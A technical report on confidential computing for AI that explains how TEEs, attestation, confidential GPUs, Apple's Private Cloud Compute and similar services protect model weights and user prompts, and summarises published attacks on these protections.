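Even a well-run external key manager may not cover every stored copy of the weights. For Google's virtual machines, the list of supported storage includes persistent disks, snapshots and machine images, but not the server's own local disk. A serving program that first copies the weights to the local disk may therefore leave a copy that the external key does not protect.

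## Confidential GPUs: keeping weights from the host

Confidential computing protects a model while it is running, which an external key manager cannot do. The hardware hides a running program's memory from the machine's administrators, and a key service releases the key that decrypts the weights only after the hardware has proved which program is requesting it.

### Protected memory

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware protects from all other software on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. Engineers often call a small one an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that debugging tools, which normally let programmers pause a program and inspect its data, do not work inside a TEE.

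Software alone can't provide this protection, because more privileged software could turn it off. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes how chipmakers built it into processors. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program reserve isolated regions of memory, and the processor encrypts their contents whenever they leave the chip. SGX suits small programs but can't easily hold a whole virtual machine.

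AMD therefore protected the virtual machine instead. It first encrypted the machine's memory, then began encrypting the processor's working data whenever control passes to the hypervisor, and finally stopped the hypervisor from tampering with the memory. AMD calls the full version SEV-SNP. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) offer similar guarantees. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. A virtual machine with either kind of protection is called a confidential virtual machine.

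SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, which the hypervisor cannot access, according to the technical primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). An administrator who tries to read a virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor should therefore get only encrypted data.

### Attestation

Protected memory would achieve little if the provider could secretly load its own program into it. Attestation lets a remote party check which program is there before sending it a secret.

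The check relies on a secret key inside the chip. The manufacturer may record the key in tiny fuses at the end of production, and it issues a certificate for the matching public key. Without such a secret, a provider could imitate a TEE in software and vouch that it was genuine.

When a confidential virtual machine starts, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of the machine's initial memory. On request, the hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the version of its own firmware and a short field that the program fills in. The recipient checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the firmware is recent enough, and that the measurement matches the expected software.

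On TDX, the short field holds 64 bytes (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). It often carries a random number that the recipient has just sent, which proves the report is new. It can also carry a public key the program has just created, so the recipient can reply with a secret only this program can read.

When software loads in stages, the hardware keeps a running record in a register, r. Each time a component loads, the hardware replaces r with H(r ‖ m), where H is a hash function, m is the hash of that component and ‖ joins two values together. Software can extend the register this way but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they load. Many servers keep such registers in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and TDX has four of its own.

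Attestation identifies the software that is running but does not show that it is safe. A program that sends weights to an outsider would still have a valid measurement. Somebody also has to inspect the source code and confirm that it builds into the program identified in the attestation report.

### From encrypted file to running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic combine these parts in their June 2025 design for a model owner who does not trust the cloud provider:

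1. The parties agree on a program that can load and run models, and record its measurement. The program contains no secrets, so everyone can inspect it.
2. The model owner encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the file in cloud storage. A root key in a key service encrypts the data key, and a rule allows the service to decrypt it only for a program with the recorded measurement.
3. The provider's host starts the program inside a TEE. The program can communicate only through a narrow channel to the host, which passes its messages on to the storage and key services.
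4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs a report containing the program's measurement and the public key, and the private key never leaves the TEE.
5. The key service checks the report. If the signature and measurement are correct, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the program's public key and sends it back.
6. The program decrypts the data key, and then the weights, inside the TEE.

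The host carries every message but can't read the data key. If an administrator changed the program, its measurement would change and the key service would refuse the request. This check is stricter than those in the external key stores that Amazon and Google sell, which approve or refuse requests based on the requesting account or the provider's stated reason.

Users can protect their prompts with the same kind of report. A user's software checks the report and encrypts the prompt with the report's public key, so that only the program in the TEE can read it. If the provider instead decrypts prompts at its own front-end server, it can read them, though the design still hides the weights from it.

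### Control of the key and the program

The model owner has to decide where to run the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the most convenient option, and some providers' services can check attestation reports without extra work, but the provider or an intruder might bypass this check. Running the key service elsewhere reduces this risk, but the owner then has to write software that checks the reports correctly, which is difficult.

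A third possibility is to also run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this. Such a service is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

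Whoever builds the program could add something to it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical program.

When the owner replaces a program because of a security flaw, they must remove the old program's measurement from the rule. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old version, let it obtain the key and then exploit the flaw. The rule must also reject programs running in debug mode, where outsiders can inspect the memory.

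### Two ways to include the AI chip

The accelerator is separate from the server's main processor, so the protection has to extend to it and ideally to the connection.

Some accelerators can themselves isolate their memory, encrypt their traffic and sign attestation reports. In the strictest arrangement, only the accelerator gets the data key, and the main processor passes along data it can't decrypt. Alternatively, a TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the accelerator. The weights are then in plaintext in both the TEE and the accelerator, each protected by hardware.

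An accelerator without native support for confidential computing can be used as an extension of a TEE on the main processor. Either the hardware lets only the TEE use the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, is treated as the TEE. The second option is simpler, but the owner must then trust an entire operating system. Data also crosses the connection to the accelerator unencrypted, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight".

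### NVIDIA's implementation

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for AI with the H100, part of its Hopper generation. The H100 supports it natively and works with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts traffic between itself and the virtual machine. The customer checks one report from the processor and another from the GPU. The GPU releases the session keys only after both checks succeed. Confidential mode also disables detailed timing and profiling tools, because their output could reveal protected data.

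The weights are in plaintext inside the GPU's memory, which the host can't read. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's design, points out that the virtual machine holds all the sensitive data before it reaches the GPU and has full power to configure the GPU. A failure of Intel's or AMD's protection of the virtual machine can therefore expose a model even if NVIDIA's part works perfectly.

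A model that is too large for one GPU runs on several, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper GPUs do not encrypt this traffic, but the next generation, Blackwell, does. In January 2026 NVIDIA announced that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would extend confidential computing across a whole rack of CPUs, GPUs and the links between them.

#### Measured slowdowns

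*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two models on a Google Cloud machine. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly switched one H100 between models. Asad and Grunseid tested Blackwell B200 chips. In the table, throughput is the amount of work the system completes in a given time.

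| Test | Hardware | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% lower throughput; 22% longer wait for the first output |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17% lower throughput; 28% longer wait |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out of memory | 31–41% lower throughput |
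| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX | Inference with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, long outputs | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | The same model | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Training | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report larger falls in throughput, of 17.7 and 21.1 percent, because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential result.

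The differences come mostly from communication between the host and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode hardly affects the calculations inside a GPU but adds about 12 microseconds to each command the host sends. In their synthetic test, producing one piece of output took 2.4 times as long when the host sent 181 commands, but only 4 percent longer when the software combined them into one. Unmodified serving software on a single B200 lost 35 to 39 percent of its speed in confidential mode.

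Encryption also limits the transfer of weights to roughly 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU. At that rate, the 141-gigabyte Llama model would take about 14 seconds to load onto one B200. The delay would be negligible for a service that loads a model once and runs it for weeks, but it recurs each time a service replaces its model, which explains the poor result that Martínez Ibarra and colleagues reported.

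Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they did not measure start-up, attestation or traffic between servers. But they made careful comparisons on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. For inference on one Blackwell server with well-adapted software, speed is no longer a strong reason to leave confidential mode off.

### What the large clouds offer

Google Cloud rents confidential virtual machines with an H100. Wang and colleagues report that customers must use one machine type, which has a single GPU and Intel TDX. The GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory can't hold Llama 3.3 70B at two bytes per weight, let alone a leading commercial model. Google also sells Confidential Space, a service for running attested programs.

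Microsoft made Azure virtual machines with one H100 and AMD's SEV-SNP generally available in September 2024. Azure places a layer of software called a paravisor between the customer's operating system and the hypervisor. The paravisor runs inside the protected area, so customers have to trust it. Rezabek and colleagues note that Azure's earlier paravisor was not open source, so outsiders could not match its measurement to source code. Microsoft has since developed an open-source paravisor, OpenHCL.

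AWS relies on Nitro, a server design that gives its staff no way to log in, instead of memory encryption that excludes the hypervisor. Its Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines without GPUs. *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing* likens them to a design that offers weaker protection because the customer still has to trust the hypervisor. On a server with NVIDIA GPUs, a customer can build a locked-down machine image and have AWS's hardware attest to it. This approach treats the whole virtual machine as the trusted execution environment. AWS designs the isolation and signs the evidence for it, whereas on Google's and Microsoft's machines, Intel or AMD signs the processor's attestation report and NVIDIA signs the GPU's.

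NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't cover the cloud providers' own AI chips. Amazon's Nitro approach doesn't depend on features of the accelerator, so Amazon can apply it to its Trainium chips. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on its own TPUs in a protected environment. Google controls the models, so other developers can't use the service to protect weights from Google. A developer considering Microsoft's Maia chips would need separate evidence about how those chips isolate memory.

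### Whom the model owner still has to trust

Confidential computing blocks the largest group of people who could otherwise copy a running model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that people with privileged access to the host, hypervisor, storage, network or data centre should not be able to see weights or keys through normal control of the platform. The model's owner instead relies on a smaller group of companies and engineers.

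| Party | Power over the weights |
|---|---|
| Host administrators, hypervisor, storage and network staff | Can't read them through normal administration, but can still stop the service |
| Makers of the processor and GPU | A design flaw or leaked signing secret could expose the weights or allow forged reports |
| People who sign firmware | A faulty or malicious update could weaken the isolation |
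| Authors of the inference code | Their program handles the weights in plaintext and could leak them |
| Whoever sets the key-release rule | Could approve a program that copies the weights |

Customers of Cohere's encrypted service have to trust NVIDIA, either Intel or AMD, and an Intel service that checks the attestation reports. Cohere publishes its own code, but some firmware from the hardware makers and cloud platforms is closed source. Attestation can confirm that this firmware is genuine and identify its version, but customers can't inspect it for flaws.

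The protection is strongest when companies other than the cloud provider run the key service and write the inference code. If the provider does both, its management could approve a new program that copies the weights, and the hardware would correctly attest to it.

### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have repeatedly broken the processor protections that confidential GPUs depend on. Some attacks require a small device on the connection between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven developed one such attack, Battering RAM, with the University of Birmingham. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) compares it with WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to newer processors, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that someone can install in minutes.

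Other attacks need control of the host but no tampering with its memory hardware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) concerns older AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers two attacks that became public in November, both on AMD processors.

| Attack | Products affected | Access and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors; AMD SEV | Physical access to the motherboard; device under €50 | Extracted protected data |
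| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors | Physical access; up to about $1,000 | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestation reports; extracted signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
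| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, May 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | Software only | Extracted the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | One brief physical visit, plus control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware; $159 in parts | On TDX, read a protected machine's memory and forged attestation reports |
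| Skyfall, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the hypervisor | Recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine |
| Mior, November 2026 | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly | Control of the hypervisor and start-up firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card | Read and changed protected memory in all 1,000 attempts; forged attestation reports |

#### The makers' replies

Intel and AMD say their products were never meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position, which also covers WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about a physical attack that De Meulemeester and others had reported. NVIDIA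 learned of TEE.fail in June 2025 and acknowledged the issue, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

Existing servers will probably remain vulnerable to physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes no update can fix the memory encryption in current processors. De Meulemeester and colleagues told Intel and AMD about DDRop before publishing it.

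AMD does treat Skyfall and Mior as flaws to fix, since SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile hypervisor. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists updates dated 12 August for both. AMD planned to give server makers complete firmware packages in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Cloud customers have to wait for their provider to install the updates.

Customers can normally set a key-release rule that rejects servers with outdated firmware. AMD supports this by giving each firmware version a different attestation key. On EPYC Milan, however, an attacker who has extracted the root secret could make an outdated server appear up to date.

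#### What the attacks mean for weights

Forged attestation reports are especially dangerous for a model owner. Someone who can forge one could present it to the key service, receive the data key and decrypt a copy of the weights file without breaking into the GPU running the model.

Chuang and colleagues showed that such a forgery can also defeat NVIDIA's check. They passed off a GPU report from a different computer as their own and ran AI programs with no protection. With an extracted Intel key, they could sign false reports on any processor. If a key-release rule accepts every genuine Intel chip, an attacker could therefore buy a server and extract its key at home, without touching the machines in the cloud. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights, which a cloud employee with access to storage might be able to copy.

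Despite these results, the protection still has some value against an ordinary rogue employee. TEE.fail and DDRop require both physical access and control of the host's software, and large providers usually give these to different people. De Meulemeester and colleagues name technicians, tampering during delivery and government orders as possible routes to the hardware. A provider's management, or a government that can compel it, could obtain both kinds of access. RAND's two highest security levels call for TEEs that resist physical attacks, but those in current server processors do not.

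### Proving where a machine is

An ordinary attestation report does not include the server's location. Physical attacks are much easier in a private workshop than in a guarded data centre, so several groups want to add it.

In July 2026, research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden revealed a related problem, in which a user's software checks a genuine server and then sends its data to a compromised one without detecting the switch. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, and Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems.

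Rezabek and colleagues propose adding a second, independent report to the processor's usual signed report about the confidential virtual machine. A TPM in the same server signs the second report, which describes how the server started. The cloud provider issues the TPM's certificate, which identifies the server as the provider's. The recipient accepts the reports only if the software measurements that appear in both match. This prevents an operator from combining a report from a real cloud server with one from a computer elsewhere.

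The system was built on whole servers with Intel TDX at Google Cloud. A mathematical proof shows that, under stated assumptions, it detects such combinations even if the host's software is malicious. It does not yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which measures software only at launch and lacks registers for recording what loads later.

A simpler method is to list the individual processors that may receive the key. An attacker who extracted a key from an unlisted server would then gain nothing. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or location checks. Secret Labs describes one such effort, a consortium also called Proof of Cloud, whose members check the locations of each other's servers. Secret Labs calls physical attacks "effectively impossible" in a data centre, which is too strong given technicians' access.

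These proposals are most useful to someone dealing with an unfamiliar operator, such as a small company that claims to run its service in Google's data centres. They do much less for a model owner who distrusts Google itself. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data centre as trusted, arguing that a provider would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own hardware.

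## Apple Private Cloud Compute: software that outsiders can check

Attestation proves which program will receive a user's data, but somebody still has to examine that program. According to *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* by Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues, a user who trusts nobody would have to download all the source code and the tools that build it, review everything for hidden functions, compile it, and compare the hash of the result with the one in the attestation report.

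They consider this impossible in practice. Reviewers find serious flaws in software many years after its release, and cloud services often change weekly, sometimes in a hurry to fix a security problem. Users therefore have to rely on others to examine the software, and need a way to confirm that the examined version is the one handling their data.

Apple built such a system, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones and computers. PCC, which Apple announced in June 2024, handles requests that need a larger model than the device can run.

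### Apple's requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements:

- Stateless computation: the servers use personal data only to answer the request, then keep none of it.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical mechanisms protect the data, without relying on outside components such as the systems that distribute traffic.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during a serious outage.
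- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
- Verifiable transparency: researchers can inspect the software and confirm that Apple's servers run the same version.

The original servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced version of its phone and computer operating systems. Apple left out debugging tools, general-purpose logging and remote shells, which are command lines that engineers use to control a machine from elsewhere. A server also can't load additional software while it is running. Staff receive only logs and measurements whose form Apple specified and audited in advance. PCC has no emergency access route, whereas Google keeps one into most of its production systems.

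Apple records the measurements of every software release in a public, append-only log. Users' devices send data only to servers that attest to running a logged release. Apple could still write a release that copied prompts, but it would have to log that release before any device would send data to a server running it, and it couldn't remove the entry later without detection.

### One request from phone to server

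Suppose someone asks their phone about a long email thread, and the question is too complex for the model on the phone.

1. The phone assembles the prompt, the choice of model and the settings. It attaches a single-use credential showing that the request is valid. Apple uses blind signatures for this, a method of signing something without seeing it, so the credential doesn't identify the user.
2. The request travels through a relay that another company operates, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
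3. Apple's load balancer, which distributes work among the servers, offers the phone a small group of servers that are probably free. It doesn't know who is asking, so it can't steer a chosen person towards a particular server.
4. The phone checks the servers' certificates and compares their attested measurements with the public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.
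5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
6. The server deletes the data. It also changes its disk's encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

An attacker who took over one server could read only a small share of requests and couldn't choose whose. Apple chose this design partly to guard against people with physical access, who might extract data from a running server despite its hardware protections.

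### What researchers can inspect and what they found

Researchers can run a nearly unmodified copy of the PCC software on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for downloading each release, checking the log's consistency, sending requests to a demonstration model and altering the software to see what happens. Apple also publishes the source code of some security components under a limited licence, including the phone's attestation checks and the filter for outgoing logs. For everything else, researchers must work from the compiled programs, which are much harder to read.

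Apple pays for reports of flaws in PCC, and in 2024 it offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code on a server. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw that earned a researcher named Drinor $150,000. When a PCC server starts, a program with full administrator rights downloads and unpacks the rest of the software. The program didn't check the file names inside some archives, so a malicious archive could write files elsewhere on the disk. In the published source code, the function meant to validate the configuration was empty, and the hash check on downloads was optional. Drinor exploited the flaw in Apple's research environment and redirected the server's telemetry, including data about inference, to an outside machine.

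According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, an attacker would have needed "a privileged network position", which an insider in a data centre might have. Apple had fixed the flaw by 18 May 2026. The public log gave no protection because the flaw was in Apple's genuine software. But publishing that software let an outsider find the mistake, which Apple's own reviewers had missed.

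### What still rests on Apple's word

Apple publishes a release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update replaces it. A new release could therefore handle prompts for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. They would then have proof of what it did, but too late to protect the data in those prompts.

The hardware is harder to check than the software. Apple photographs the servers' components at high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a switch that detects tampering, and inspects it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. These steps make it difficult for a supplier or technician to add anything to a server. They don't rule out a hidden function in a chip Apple designed. Apple also issues the certificates that phones accept.

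Users also depend on Apple's phone software to carry out the checks, and on the relay company not to help Apple link requests to internet addresses. Apple could in principle weaken the checks through a phone update, but the many researchers who study its phones might discover the change. Secretly changing one server would have no effect unless phones accepted the change.

### Apple's software on Google's machines

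Until 2026, PCC ran only in Apple's own data centres or in space Apple rented for its own servers. That January, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement (Google, 2026) that Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In June, Apple began extending PCC to Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, by Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) of Google, describes the result as a serving platform the two companies built together.

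These machines use NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two additions meant to address the weaknesses of such hardware. The first is an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the PCC fleet, which should prevent an attacker from substituting a machine from elsewhere. The second is that attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers for components that could leak user data, so forging one manufacturer's reports shouldn't be enough. Apple retains control of the PCC software and promises to publish all the programs, including those that run beneath the protected virtual machine.

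With PCC on Google Cloud, a large customer is therefore trying to shut out its own cloud provider. There is still little public evidence that it works. In June Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year. By early October Apple had not announced on its security blog that the rollout was complete. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple's own servers still run in parallel, and that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions are involved or how much capacity Apple has committed to.

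### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service similar to Apple's, with anonymous tokens, a relay that other companies operate, and servers that staff can't enter even in an emergency. AMD's memory encryption protects the general-purpose servers, and a hardened platform with similar properties protects Google's TPU chips.

The main difference is who checks the servers. A phone accepts a Private AI Compute server because the server can use a particular key, which Google's internal systems let it use after comparing its attestation with reference values that Google holds. Google publishes hashes of the server programs, but nobody can read a program from its hash. In November 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the software. The following June, *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open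 alternative for ordinary servers, still described Google's guarantees as difficult to verify because neither the source code nor the finished programs were available.

Google hired NCC Group, which had earlier reviewed the design of Amazon's Nitro servers, to examine the service. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, which included reading the source code of some components. They did not examine the AMD-based platform or the phone apps. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report that timing differences at the relay might identify a user under particular conditions. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users hides the differences. Other flaws could have let an attacker block legitimate users.

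Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get strong protection against a rogue administrator, but that Google can still expose their data if it decides to "as a whole organization". Borg Prime, the system that coordinates Google's servers, could authorise a modified front-end server that sent copies of prompts elsewhere. They consider some such power unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip that runs the model could add a way to extract data. The available alternatives, such as splitting each calculation among several companies so that none sees the real data, are far too slow for AI.

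That is right about the hardware, but Apple's design shows that Google could reduce its power over the software. A phone that checked a public log itself would not have to accept Borg Prime's authorisation.

### WhatsApp's Private Processing

Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users apply AI to encrypted messages without revealing them to Meta. It runs on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) summarises the security firm's 12-week review, which found 28 issues, eight of them rated high severity. NCC Group's *Reports* lists the firm's 2025 review of WhatsApp's message summaries.

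Several of the serious flaws allowed a server to pass attestation while doing something the check had missed. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* gives four examples:

- The server loaded some settings after the hardware had measured its software, and an attacker could use them to add code.
- The measurement left out tables that describe the server's hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to present a fake device that read protected memory.
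- The check accepted the firmware version that the server reported, not the version in AMD's certificate, so an outdated server could appear up to date.
- The attestation report contained no new random number from the user's device. Someone who stole a server's session key could therefore keep reusing an old report to impersonate it.

Trail of Bits also found that changing the keys used to encrypt relayed requests could reveal the sender. A server that gives one user a different key can recognise every request encrypted with that key.

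Meta has since fixed the problem of reused reports, but the server-switching flaw that the TU Dresden researchers revealed in July 2026 also affects Private Processing. Attestation is evidently easy to get wrong, even for a company with Meta's resources, and outside review is valuable because it can find such mistakes before an attacker does.

### Memory between requests

Apple and Google are both moving away from servers that keep nothing after each request. By August 2026, ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, had recorded a new entry in the contents of Apple's PCC security guide. The entry describes an agent that holds conversations and keeps limited information between requests. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google wants its assistants to remember users across devices by storing data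 on its servers. Trail of Bits lists an audit of that memory in September 2026.

Such features are useful, but they weaken the protection that comes from not keeping data. An attacker who breaks into a stateless server can't read last month's conversations, because the server no longer has them. Once a service stores conversations, their privacy also depends on who can use the keys to the stored copy.

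### A public ledger for any service

Apple's log covers only Apple's service. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose a Code Transparency Service that companies could share. An update to a confidential AI service would go through four steps:

1. The company offering the service reviews the update and signs a claim, a statement that endorses the hash of the new program.
2. The transparency service checks the claim against its rules, adds it to a public ledger and returns a receipt.
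3. The cloud provider receives the program, claim and receipt, and starts the program in protected hardware.
4. The user's software checks that the hash in the claim matches the one in the attestation report, and that the receipt is valid, before it sends any data.

The rules could require approved versions of outside components, or a build that others can reproduce. A receipt can show that an entry was still the latest as of a recent date, which prevents a cloud provider from quietly running an old version with a known flaw.

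Receipts stay small because the ledger is a Merkle tree. The transparency service hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. A receipt contains the signed root and the few hashes needed to recompute the root from a single entry. For a ledger with 2²⁰ entries (about a million), a receipt needs 20 of these hashes. Changing an old entry would change the root.

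Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues give the example of a government that forces a provider to spy on one user. The provider sends that user's requests to a server running a modified program, which answers them normally but also forwards copies. The attestation and the provider's signature are both genuine. But if the user's software requires a receipt, the provider has to enter the modified program in the public ledger, where an auditor may find it.

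The ledger does not prevent the spying, and it can deter it only if auditors check the entries. Its designers accept this because users can't wait for an audit before every security update. They point to the similar public logs of website certificates, which hold more than 10 billion entries and have helped keep certificate issuers to agreed rules. The ledger's operator could also cheat, for example by showing different histories to different people, but anyone who compared the signed receipts would have proof.

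### Ranking the ways to check a provider

Auditors' certificates are the most common evidence that cloud customers receive. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. SOC 3 is a shorter version without the detailed tests.

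EY (2026) produced a SOC 3 report on how Apple approves new PCC servers. Each server must pass five checks, which require several people, before an offline system signs its certificate. EY concluded that the controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. It did not examine physical security at the three companies that house some of the servers, or the integrity of Apple's AI services. EY also warns that controls can fail to prevent or detect problems, and its terms bar most outside readers from relying on the report.

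The table ranks six kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest, for a customer who worries that the provider itself may be dishonest.

| Evidence | What the customer gets | What a dishonest provider could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise and a legal claim if the provider breaks it | Any access that the customer never discovers |
| Auditor's certificate | An outside opinion on certain controls over a stated period | Access that the auditor's tests missed, systems outside the scope, and later changes |
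| Commissioned design review | A search for flaws by specialists | Differences between what it showed the reviewers and what it runs |
| Provider's access log | A continuing record of staff access to the customer's own data | Any access that it leaves out |
| Attestation | Hardware evidence of which program is running | A harmful function in a program that no outsider has read |
| Attestation with public logs and rebuildable code | Evidence that the running program matches code that anyone can read | A backdoor subtle enough to escape reviewers, or a change to the hardware |

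The middle of this order is debatable. An access log ranks above a design review because it keeps recording after the reviewers leave, and because customers can compare it with their own support tickets. A customer who mainly fears a badly designed system would get more from the review. The contract is weak evidence, but it gives customers a way to act on a breach they find through any of the other five.

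Attestation is the first item in the table whose evidence comes from the hardware. This helps more when a company other than the provider made the hardware, and less when the provider made it, as with Apple's original servers, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Nitro. PCC doesn't quite meet the standard in the last row because Apple publishes all the finished programs but only part of the source code, so outsiders can't rebuild a complete release.

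### Adapting these services to protect weights

PCC, Private AI Compute and Private Processing protect users' prompts from the company that runs the service. That company also chooses the model and controls the software that loads it. A developer that wanted to run its own model on such a service without letting the operator copy the weights would need a different arrangement.

The developer would have to hold the key to the weights and give it only to attested software, as the model provider does in Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' example. The developer would also need to inspect each software release before it could receive the key. Apple's 90-day delay would be too long, and discovering a harmful release afterwards would help little, because a thief who copies the weights once has the whole model permanently.

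Some of Apple's other defences would not protect model weights. Spreading requests among many servers limits how many prompts an attacker can read from one of them, but every server that runs the model, or group of servers that shares a large one, needs the weights, so breaking into one server or group may be enough to steal them. Deleting data after each request doesn't help either, because the weights have to stay in memory for the next request. The developer would therefore depend more heavily on the hardware and on strict limits on what the software can send out.

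Apple's arrangement with Google has some of the necessary parts, because Apple controls the software on Google's machines. But Apple's published promises for those machines concern user data and do not mention its model weights.

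## Microsoft's digital escorts in the Pentagon's cloud

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute so that users would not have to trust the people who maintain its servers. The US government relies more on rules about who may maintain the servers it uses. In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica revealed how Microsoft had dealt with one such rule for almost ten years. Engineers abroad, some of them in China, wrote commands for the Defense Department's cloud systems, and Americans with security clearances, whose job title was "digital escort", entered them.

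### Citizenship, clearances and contracts

Since 2011, companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies have gone through FedRAMP, the government's security approval scheme. They must explain how they will ensure that staff who handle sensitive federal data have passed background screening.

The Defense Department has further requirements for cloud providers. Its IT agency, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), publishes them in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which divides data into impact levels. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Level 5 adds unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to Secret. Microsoft used escorts at Levels 4 and 5, which include material that directly supports military operations.

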